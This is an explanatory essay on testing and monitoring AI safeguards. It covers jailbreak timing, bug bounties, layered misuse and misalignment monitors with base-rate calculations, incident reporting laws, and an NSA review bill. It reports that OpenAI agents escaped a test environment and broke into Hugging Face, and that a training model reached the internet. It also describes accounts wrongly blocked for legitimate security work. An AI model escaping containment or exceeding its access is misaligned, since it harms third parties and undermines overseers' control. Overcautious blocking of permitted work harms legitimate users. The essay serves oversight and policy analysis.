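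AISI passes its findings to the companies so that they can fix the problems before others learn of them. Attackers also benefit from secrecy, because a jailbreak they keep to themselves is likely to last longer, but then it helps only one group. A jailbreak posted on a public forum helps many people until the developer sees it, which may not take long. The example of 1,000 users is therefore somewhat pessimistic, since widely shared jailbreaks don't usually last long.

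A closed group of 30 criminals may be more of a problem. Seven hours of searching works out to 14 minutes per member, and nobody outside the group has a reason to report the jailbreak. The developer would have to detect it through its own monitoring, for example by noticing repeated attempts on related accounts.

A fix can also be so narrow that a small change to the jailbreak makes it work again. OpenAI tested Astra with old jailbreaks and systematic variations of them, and none produced a working exploit on its benchmark. Outside testers could check for narrow fixes more directly by timing how long it takes to find the first jailbreak, and then a second one after the fix. If the first takes seven hours and the second takes 20 minutes, the developer has blocked one attack without solving the underlying problem. If the second takes 15 hours, the fix has probably made the whole system stronger.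 Davies expects attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods, so a developer would need to repeat the measurement after release.

### What an unclaimed bounty shows

Some companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting ways past the safeguards. AISI mentions these programmes as a way for developers to learn about attacks already spreading online. They can bring in many more people, with more varied ideas, than a developer could employ.

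Bounty participants are people who would rather have the money or the credit than use the jailbreak. That includes security researchers and hobbyists, but mostly excludes spies and ransomware gangs. The size of the prize also affects who takes part. If a bounty paid $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a specialist who expected to spend 100 hours on it, with a one in four chance of winning, could expect to earn $50 an hour. Many people with the right skills could earn more elsewhere. If nobody claims the prize, the safeguards may be very good, or the best jailbreakers may have been doing other work.

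The number of hours people spent trying helps to tell these apart. Assume that participants have the same small chance of success in every hour they work. If they work *H* hours in total and find nothing, then, with 95% confidence, the average time to find a jailbreak is at least

*H* ÷ ln 20 ≈ *H* ÷ 3

So 300 hours without success suggests an average of at least 100 hours for people like those who took part. If beginners had spent those 300 hours, the result would reveal little about how long an expert would need. The formula also shows why OpenAI should publish the hours its four firms spent on Astra. If they spent 1,200 hours between them, their failure would be strong evidence that a jailbreak is hard to find, but if they spent 30, it would show only that finding one takes more than about ten hours on average, which is not much more than AISI's experts needed on earlier models.

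A claimed prize is easier to interpret than an unclaimed one because it proves that a jailbreak exists and gives the developer something to fix. An unclaimed prize is useful evidence only if the company publishes how many people took part, how experienced they were, how long they worked, what access they had and which requests they had to get the model to answer. Even then, someone may have found a jailbreak and not submitted it because they thought it was worth more than the prize.

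### Results with and without safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (early 2025) proposes that companies publish results from tests run both before and after they add safeguards, because capability results and safeguard results can each mislead on their own. The later tests should include attempts to get past the safeguards.

The proposal tests four models of the time to illustrate the difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored 70–75% on questions about potentially dangerous chemistry. When the researchers turned the questions into openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Knowledge scores alone would have made the two models look equally risky. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15% but scored only 45% on the questions, so a failure of its safeguards would have mattered less. These figures are only a demonstration, because the researchers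 had no access to versions without safeguards and used harmless-looking questions instead.

At the time, few companies reported both what their models could do with fewer refusals and how the finished products performed. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic reported only the first for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google reported only the second for Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for its open-weight model R1.

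OpenAI's 2026 cards go much further. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, Astra scored 48% on all the questions and 63% when OpenAI left out those Astra had refused. For some of the hardest biology tests, OpenAI also gives scores for a version of Astra trained not to refuse. SecureBio tested Astra's biological abilities with the classifiers off, then tested the safeguards separately. Astra refused 82.9% of the prompts that SecureBio thought it should refuse, a clear improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused more of the harmless prompts, 4.7% compared with about 1%. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 also reports on both abilities and safeguards.

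The Astra card reports tests of defensive security work, including tasks that required an exploit to demonstrate a flaw. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% in the version for vetted security professionals. The tasks and the model are the same, so almost all of the difference must come from the safeguards.

The card doesn't give a score on these tasks for someone with a jailbreak, which is the number a reader worried about attackers would most want. The 2.4% is what people get if they ask normally. Someone with a jailbreak would get more, perhaps close to 92%. Developers could measure this by running the same tasks a third time, after experts had spent a fixed number of hours attacking the safeguards. An invented model might score 90% without safeguards, 3% with them and 70% after ten hours of expert work. Only the third result would show that the safeguards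 stop casual users but not anyone who has a copy of the experts' jailbreak.

Publishing the third number could help attackers by showing them which product is easiest to break. OpenAI already keeps its full safeguards report private, partly because some details could help attackers. The method behind a jailbreak should certainly stay private, but a percentage and a number of hours would reveal much less. Attackers can also find the weakest products themselves, and an expert needed only ten minutes to get past the safeguards on some of the models AISI tested.

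## Monitoring use after release

An attacker who gets past a hosted model's safeguards still leaves a record on the developer's computers, and developers search these records to find such attackers. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes the usual process. If a filter classifies an answer as unsafe, the system blocks it and starts an automated review, and staff look at the case when needed. OpenAI may then suspend the account, investigate the user further and, in the worst cases, notify the police.

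### From a blocked answer to a police report

The fastest check is a classifier that screens each request, each answer or both. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research papers from January 2026, Anthropic's classifiers check a request and its answer together, while Google DeepMind's check only the request. Checking both helps when a vague question gets a dangerously specific answer. The DeepMind classifiers screen for hacking, and known jailbreaks still got past every version more than 1% of the time. Classifiers are good at catching novices who ask openly for something forbidden or copy a jailbreak the developer has already seen, but much worse at catching trained scientists whose requests look like ordinary work.

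A person's purpose may become clear only over a whole conversation. A question about how a door lock works is harmless by itself, but less so after twenty messages about a hated neighbour. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. Reviewing whole conversations catches angry or careless people who reveal what they want, but a professional criminal has no reason to reveal it.

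Developers also look at an account's history, because harm can be spread over many requests that each look innocent (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*). Under its October plans, OpenAI can temporarily pause an account after several chats that fixate on violence. History is most useful against attackers who need help for a long time, such as a novice who keeps running into problems in a laboratory, and of little use against someone who opens an account, finishes an attack in six hours and never comes back.

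The developer can then look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment card. Links can expose a group that passes a jailbreak around, or a banned user who has returned under another name. They are harder to find when users reach the model through another company, since a reseller with 10,000 customers may look like one busy customer. From 20 November 2026, services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models need OpenAI's approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). An app that only uses a model for its own features doesn't need this approval, so OpenAI may still depend on the app's operator to identify its users.

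Human investigators can do things that automated systems do badly, such as checking whether someone who claims to be a security tester has permission to test a network. Their work produces most of the detailed cases in the companies' threat reports. But they can read only a tiny share of the traffic, and they mostly start from a classifier's flag or an outside tip, so they may never see an attacker who triggers neither.

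Finally, the developer can ban the user. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who get around its safeguards may lose access. A ban stops casual users and slows others down, but it doesn't stop anyone who has a second account or a downloaded open-weight model. Referring the user to the police is the only step that can stop them from acting without the model. The developer needs to know roughly who and where the user is, and a referral is unlikely to achieve much against a foreign government's spies.

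### Looking for 100 conversations among 100 million

Almost all conversations are innocent, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and it affects any test for something very rare.

Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a model every day, and 100 of those conversations are malicious. A quick classifier catches 99% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent ones. A slower automated reviewer then checks the flagged conversations, keeping 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

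| | Malicious | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged by the quick classifier | 99 | About 100,000 |
| Kept by the slower reviewer | About 94 | About 1,000 |

The share of alarms that are true is

(*d* × *M*) ÷ (*d* × *M* + *f* × *I*)

Here *M* and *I* are the numbers of malicious and innocent conversations, *d* is the share of malicious ones that the system flags, and *f* is the share of innocent ones that it flags. With the quick classifier alone, about one flagged conversation in 1,000 is malicious. After the slower review, about one in 12 is.

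Human reviewers must therefore read about 1,094 conversations a day. At 15 minutes each, that is 274 hours of work, or 34 people working eight hours every day of the year. Without the slower automated review, it would take more than 3,100 people. The two stages together miss about six malicious conversations a day.

The calculation assumes that the slower reviewer can filter out most of the classifier's false alarms. If both systems react to the same harmless features, such as the names of dangerous viruses, the slower one may keep 20% of the false alarms, and the human reviewers would then receive 20,000 innocent conversations a day. A large company might manage 34 human reviewers, but it would struggle to find the about 600 needed for this.

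Even with the better result, staff would read about 365,000 innocent conversations a year, some of them very private. If the developer also blocked every answer that the quick classifier flagged, it would interrupt about 100,000 innocent conversations a day. That may be acceptable in biology, where a missed attack could kill thousands and the interrupted user loses a few minutes. Measures that harm users more should require more checks, so the quick classifier's flags alone would be a terrible basis for closing accounts.

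Repeated flags are much stronger evidence of misuse than a single one. If a classifier catches only half of malicious conversations and an attacker has ten of them, the chance that it flags at least three is about 95%. An innocent user with 100 conversations a month, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag, has only about a 0.015% chance of getting at least three. So a developer that waits for a third flag can catch persistent attackers with a mediocre classifier, although waiting gives them time to do some harm.

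Monitoring wrongly flags some users more often than others. A virologist may be wrongly flagged every week. People who take software apart to see how it works have a similar problem, because hackers do this too. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* describes a user who says OpenAI banned his account after he used Codex, its programming agent, to examine Samsung televisions. Only the user's word supports this, but an OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, replied that nobody should lose an account just for such work. He called the blocks largely accidental and said OpenAI was fixing the problem.

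Matt Brown, a security consultant who had run into similar restrictions, said they gave him a reason to invest in his own hardware and other models. He has already used an open-weight model to study a gas monitor. When overcautious monitoring drives away users like him, the developer loses customers and can no longer see what they do. Some attackers will presumably leave for the same reason.

### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face break-in

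The most detailed public account of new monitoring in 2026 concerns OpenAI's own research, where the danger was a model acting without permission rather than a customer misusing it. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

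OpenAI had not been monitoring the escaped model's behaviour. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reports. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a separate security tool had raised an alarm on 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several other signs. More detectors would have helped fill the gap in monitoring, but they would not have helped with alarms that nobody acted on.

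OpenAI then changed both. In August, it made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, the rule covers every use with tools. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it calls the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

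This monitoring takes computing equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models need to run, though the figure varies a lot from task to task. Press reports sometimes misstate it as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing, much of which goes to other work.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a system in layers that limits the cost. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains the main steps:

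1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI set them to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms in return. A random 5% of the activity they pass also goes on to the next check.
2. Another model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its staff's use of Codex skip the small classifiers and start here.
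3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to check the evidence.

For sensitive work, another automated check compares the agent's transcript with network records before any alert goes to a person, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026).

A simple formula gives the cost of putting a cheap check before an expensive one:

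total cost = cost of the cheap check + (share passed on × cost of the expensive check)

Suppose the first check adds 1% to the compute needed to run a model, and the second check takes as much compute as the model itself. If the first check flags 0.1% of activity, and the second check reviews that plus a random 5% of the rest, the two checks together add about 6%. Running the second check on everything would add 100%.

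The random sample helps OpenAI find kinds of misbehaviour that its small classifiers don't recognise. It would work less well on public chats. In the example of 100 million conversations, the quick classifier misses one malicious conversation a day. A 5% sample would add about 5 million conversations to the daily review and catch a missed one once every 20 days on average.

To test the new system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July. Business Today reports that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, which would have been plenty of time to stop them. But OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI also knew what the incident looked like when it improved the system. The replay can't show whether staff would have responded to the alarm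 any better than they did in June.

A real escape in September is better evidence. During training, a model found a way to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alarm three minutes later. That is one success, and the system may have missed other escapes. METR will examine how OpenAI monitors its largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and this outside assessment should reveal more.

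These times don't show how quickly OpenAI would notice a malicious customer. In its own research, the company knows who started each job and what it is for. It can pause a job on an uncertain alert and lose only some computing time, and monitoring the agents doesn't intrude on any customer's privacy. With the public, it has to guess what a stranger intends, and acting on a false alarm interrupts a legitimate customer's work.

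OpenAI's Control Room system, which covers its research computers, can halt research jobs within 35 seconds. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the public service has separate means of taking down a model. Taking down a public model would cut off every user, so to stop a single attacker the developer needs to find and close that attacker's accounts.

Still, the separation is loosening. In November, OpenAI wrote that it monitors its most advanced models in most external settings as well as most internal ones. A classifier that detects an agent breaking into a network should be useful whether the agent is acting on its own or for a criminal.

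### What additional monitoring would cost

Developers could do more in at least five ways. The table compares the main costs.

| Measure | Attackers it would help to catch | Cost in privacy | Cost in computing | Users it might wrongly block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping records for longer | People who plan for months | More private text that could leak | Mostly storage | People with old false flags |
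| Memory across sessions | People who start a new chat for each question | One chat affects how the system treats the next | Moderate, since reviews cover more text | Novelists and researchers |
| Watching what agents do | Groups whose agents carry out attacks | The monitor sees users' files and systems | High | Security testers |
| Sharing between companies | People who switch to another model | Companies learn about one another's users | Low | Anyone whom one company has wrongly banned |
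| Publishing detection rates | None directly, but it exposes weak monitoring | Low if companies publish only totals | Low, but tests take staff time | None directly |

Storing conversations for longer helps most against slow attackers. The lone student in the earlier example plans for 60 days. If the developer deletes conversations after 30 days, an investigator who looks at his account on the last day sees only the last 30 days of his conversations. Keeping everything for a year would solve this, but the developer would then hold a year of medical worries and family quarrels from people who have done nothing wrong, and thieves or courts might obtain them. One compromise is to delete the text after 30 days and keep only the classifier's flags. The developer could still see that an account had been suspicious for months, but it could no longer check whether the old flags were right.

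OpenAI plans to use some memory across chats so that ChatGPT is more careful with information someone could misuse when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). This seems a sensible use of weak evidence, because the user gets a more cautious answer but keeps the account. But a crime novelist may find the model unhelpful about chemistry and never learn why.

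An agent's actions are better evidence of misuse than a chat is. Someone who asks how attackers steal passwords may be a student, but an agent that is copying a company's password database without permission is doing something wrong whatever its user says. It is hard to tell whether the agent has permission, because companies pay security testers to do the same things.

Fast reviews leave more time to stop an attack. An alarm 30 minutes into a six-hour attack would leave five and a half hours to stop it, provided somebody responds. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents* reports that a model reviewed tens of millions of runs by OpenAI staff's coding agents in about five months and rated each within 30 minutes of its end. OpenAI eventually wants to check actions before the agent carries them out. That could prevent harm that a later review can only limit, but it would slow down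 every task. If each check took two seconds, a task with 300 actions would take ten minutes longer.

Public agents might not need the full 20% that OpenAI spends on its own research. If they did, an agent that costs $50 a month to run would cost $60, and the developer would have to raise its price or accept a smaller profit. Developers could spend less by monitoring only agents that connect to other computers, but would miss an agent that writes malware for someone else to use.

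Sharing information between companies would help with attackers who use several models, like the person behind the FortiGate campaign. Companies already accept this principle for child abuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* calls it well established that fighting online predators requires many organisations to coordinate. However, companies can recognise a known abuse image by its digital fingerprint, while a conversation about viruses has no such definite marker. If five companies each wrongly banned 1,000 different people a year and honoured one another's bans, 5,000 innocent people a year would lose access to all five products. It would be safer for companies to share jailbreaks and signs of an attack, and for each to investigate its own users before banning anyone.

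Publishing detection rates would burden users the least, but the rates are hard to measure because a developer can count its true alarms but not the attackers it missed. The best way to estimate them is to hire testers who behave like attackers from ordinary accounts, without telling the reviewers which accounts they are. If the system caught 180 of 200 such testers, the estimated detection rate for attackers like them would be 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 85% to 93%. The developer should report separate rates for novices and experts, since a system that catches nearly all novices may miss most experts.

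Outsiders can find problems too. CNA cites the non-profit Common Sense Media, which found that ChatGPT's version for teenagers often alerted parents late or not at all when teenagers talked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Those conversations have little to do with attacks, but the result shows that a company can announce an alert system that works poorly.

Attackers could use published detection rates, like published jailbreak results, to pick the weakest product. A commenter on the forum LessWrong similarly worries that publishing how much of a model's output OpenAI monitors might let a model learn to exploit the figure. But publishing detection rates would also put pressure on companies with low rates to improve, so releasing totals for broad groups of attackers after a delay seems worth the risk.

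### When to warn the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had found her ChatGPT account in June 2025 through its systems for detecting abuse. The company considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the activity didn't meet its threshold for a referral, and banned the account. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) both report these events.

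CIPPIC (2026), a Canadian internet-law clinic, adds that the conversations that caused the alarm described scenarios involving gun violence, and that she kept using ChatGPT through other accounts after the ban. OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting.

The classifier worked, so a better one would not have changed this outcome. The failures came afterward, when OpenAI didn't keep her off its service and didn't pass on what it knew. Banning her gave the police no information. Nobody can be sure that a report in June would have prevented the shooting in February, but the police could have combined it with anything else they knew about her.

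OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW (2026).

In many places, a therapist who learns that a patient seriously intends to hurt someone has a duty to warn the victim or the police. The argument for giving developers a similar duty is that they may be the only ones who know. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, while a developer has only text from a stranger, who may be writing a story or may only be angry. A developer also has far more users than any therapist has patients, so the base-rate problem applies here too.

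Suppose reviewers confirm disturbing talk of violence in 5,000 accounts a year, and five of those accounts belong to people who will attack someone. If the developer refers all 5,000 to the police, they hear about all five attackers and 4,995 other people. If it refers only the 200 that mention a particular target, a date or access to a weapon, it might include three of the attackers. The police could investigate 200 cases properly, but two attackers would go unreported. A police visit can also go badly for someone in distress, and people who expect one may stop confiding in the chatbot or in other people.

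Most of these harms fall on people who have threatened nobody, so some threshold for reporting users is necessary. OpenAI's 2025 threshold now looks too high, and the company has changed it. By late February 2026, it was saying that its new rules would have sent the Tumbler Ridge case to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). It is harder to judge how many other people would be reported under such rules than to write rules that fit a past case.

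OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny notes that this is the company's own figure and comes without a breakdown. It could include 200 serious threats or a handful among many misunderstandings. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027 and then every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* reports that the first will cover the second half of 2026 and include data and anonymised examples. To judge the threshold for referral, readers would need to know how many accounts reviewers considered referring, how many they referred, and in how many of those cases the police found a real danger. They would also need to know how many banned users OpenAI later found on new accounts.

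## What laws and agreements require

Developers choose most of their tests and monitoring themselves, but the European Union and California now require some of this work by law. The EU's AI Act places safety duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how to meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signing the Code is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

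California's main law on the subject is SB 53, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives its full text. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the law as a milder successor to a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. In September 2026, the governor also signed SB 813, which covers outside verification. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the text. The table shows what the three laws require of a developer.

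| Law | Testing before release | Outside access | Monitoring | Incident reporting | Penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for developers that follow the Code | A full risk assessment, with tests of the model and its safeguards | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Required, but the developer chooses the methods | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
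| California SB 53 | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | None required, but the developer must disclose how far it used outsiders | No duty to monitor users | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | None | None required | None | None | None | 1 January 2027 |

Articles 101 and 113 of the EU's AI Act set its fines and dates. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

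### What the European Code adds

Under the Code, a developer may release a model only after it has assessed the risks and judged them acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case its testers failed to get the model's best performance, the model's abilities improve later or attackers get past the safeguards. It then reports to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The report must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the model at its most capable. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can read some of the model's answers.

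The AI Office doesn't have to approve the model before release. The developer can submit its report on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office has an interim report and considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The Code requires the developer to justify its decision to release the model, but gives the AI Office no set period to examine the evidence first.

The Code also sets no fixed minimum time for testing. It requires that testers, whether the developer's own staff or outside evaluators, have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, and it gives at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as an appropriate length for most risks and methods. Four weeks is plenty for an automated question set, and AISI's experts needed only hours to find some of their jailbreaks. But the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial worked for eight weeks, and the researchers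 needed more time to prepare the trial and analyse the results. A developer that relied on the four-week example would probably never run such a trial before a release.

Developers must bring in independent evaluators unless one of two exceptions applies. The first covers a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one the developer has already assessed. The second covers a developer that searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. That developer may go ahead, but must count the lack of outside tests as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could apply quite often if only a few organisations can test for biological weapons and all of them are busy.

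Outsiders get stronger rights after release. The developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable public version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not punish them for publishing what they find, as long as they follow rules such as leaving users' confidential data alone. Normally, it can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. Outside researchers could use this access to measure how well the model performs for someone with a jailbreak, a result missing from the Astra card.

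The rules on monitoring are much looser. Monitoring is mainly meant to show whether a model's overall risk is still acceptable, and catching individual attackers matters mostly because it helps developers judge that risk. The Code suggests methods such as user feedback, bug bounties, searches of public forums and known malware, and logging that protects privacy. It doesn't require a particular detection rate, so a developer could follow it and still catch few attackers.

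### When a developer has to report an incident

The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. It must update the authorities at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

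California's deadlines are simpler, but SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack counts towards this only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. The FortiGate attack would fall outside the definition because the attacker chose the victims and gave up on difficult ones. Under the European Code, the developer of a model that led to such an attack would probably have to report it within five days.

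Under both California law and the Code, the time limit starts when the developer finds out. Suppose two developers' models each play a part in a serious breach. The first developer notices within a day and has to report it within five more days. The second has poor monitoring and learns of the breach from a newspaper four months later, but can report it then and still be on time. How useful the deadline is depends on monitoring, which California doesn't require and the Code leaves largely to the developer.

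Neither the Code nor SB 53 would have required OpenAI to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, even if she had lived in Europe or California. The Code's deadlines are for reporting to regulators after serious harm has occurred. SB 53 has a 24-hour rule for imminent danger, but it covers only incidents that meet the law's definition, and a user account full of violent scenarios does not.

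### Promises that California can enforce

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results by the day they release a model. They can do this in a system card.

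Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own framework risked mainly embarrassment. Now California's attorney general can sue it. But the developer writes the framework, so cautious lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise of "an uplift trial with at least 200 novices before each major release." The law partly makes up for this by requiring a developer to publish and justify any important change within 30 days, so a company can't quietly weaken an existing promise.

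California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for the largest developers. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every 26 minutes. Under the AI Act, the same company could face a fine of up to $600 million. Wages for the 870-person laboratory trial would come to more than three times California's maximum fine, so a developer that promised such a trial and skipped it would save money even after paying the maximum for one violation. Bad publicity may deter a developer more than California's fine does, but only if somebody finds out about the violation. SB 53 makes that a little more likely by protecting employees who work on these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities.

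California's two newer laws may make it easier to find a trustworthy AI auditor, but neither requires anyone to use one. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write rules for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. They may charge the developer a market price, but the payment can't depend on the result. Hiring one is explicitly optional under the law, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, also calls the scheme voluntary. A developer might still want an audit because a court can consider it as evidence if somebody sues over harm. AB 1405 became law on the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports.

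### Voluntary arrangements with the US government

The federal government has mostly asked developers to cooperate. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to draw up a framework under which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the order states that this does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval. The government can still stop a release by other means, such as the export-control order it used against Claude Fable 5.

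The European Code suggests at least 20 business days, while the order allows up to 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days. A developer could therefore meet the order's terms by handing over its model for only a weekend.

The order also affects which government gets a model first. If the UK AI Security Institute counts as one of the other trusted partners, US agencies could have a model for a month before the institute does. That head start would reduce the institute's testing time if the launch date stayed the same, even though the institute has published far more about jailbreaks than its American counterpart. Giving both governments access on the same day would avoid this, but US officials may want to learn of a dangerous ability before anyone abroad does.

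In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that officials finished the framework on time in August. It covers tests of how well models can hack. CBS News found on 10 September that the White House had still not published it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell how long the tests last, which results would worry the government or what a developer should do about a bad result.

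On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration hasn't said how it will check that the companies comply, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A company that broke the accord would face no legal penalty. An outside auditor could still make a difference if the company published the findings, but the company could also keep them private.

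### The American AI Security Act

A bill now before Congress would replace voluntary access with compulsory review. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House of Representatives on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, access to certain powerful models before their release and again after substantial changes. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

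The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

As of 17 November, the bill was with the House Intelligence Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill hasn't passed by then, which seems very likely, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

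Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight. Voluntary testing works for developers that want to take part, but the developer that most needs checking may decline. Competition also discourages developers from taking part, because a company that waits a month for a review can lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas a compulsory review would delay them all equally.

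He also says that private testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. Clearances matter because the best tests for some weapons depend on secret information. The NSA may know about capable attackers who never appear in the companies' threat reports, and could use this knowledge to base its tests on more realistic attackers.

However, a delay keeps a model from everyone, including security teams who would use it to find and fix flaws. Reviews after substantial changes could be a particular problem, because if new safeguards counted as a substantial change, the law could delay them for a month while customers kept using the weaker version. Exempting changes that only strengthen safeguards would solve most of this problem, though someone would have to check that each change qualified.

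The NSA is also an awkward choice because it breaks into foreign computer networks as part of its job, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. Because the agency works in secret, the public might never learn why it cleared a model. No American review can recall the open-weight models that people around the world have already downloaded.

The rule on missed deadlines prevents a slow or hostile agency from blocking a model indefinitely, but it makes the agency's capacity crucial. Suppose six developers each submit six models or major updates a year, for a total of 36, and the NSA can review three at once. If each review takes 30 days, the agency can finish about 36 a year and keep up. If each takes 60 days, it can finish only about 18, and the other half could go on sale without a completed review. The agency would then face pressure to do quick reviews, which are worst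 at finding unexpected abilities.

Compulsory review seems worth having for the few models that might give attackers a large new advantage, but hard to justify for every update. Congress could require a short screening test for every model and reserve the full 30-day review for those that score well above anything already on sale. That would be cheaper, and the NSA would miss fewer deadlines. The screening test would also need a fixed baseline like OpenAI's to catch gradual improvements.

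### The people who would do the testing

The US government already has a testing centre, CAISI, at the Commerce Department. It receives only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now also runs the centre.

If CAISSI tested the same 36 models a year and did nothing else, it would have about $278,000 for each. That would pay for some expert red-teaming and automated tests, but only about a twelfth of the wages in the 870-person laboratory trial. With the British institute's funding, it would have about $2.2 million per model.

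CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still worked with Scale AI on the chemistry test released in October, but a set of questions doesn't show the public whether a model on sale is dangerous. The Associated Press compares the safety reports to car crash tests, in which government researchers crash new cars and publish the results so that buyers and rival manufacturers can see which cars did badly.

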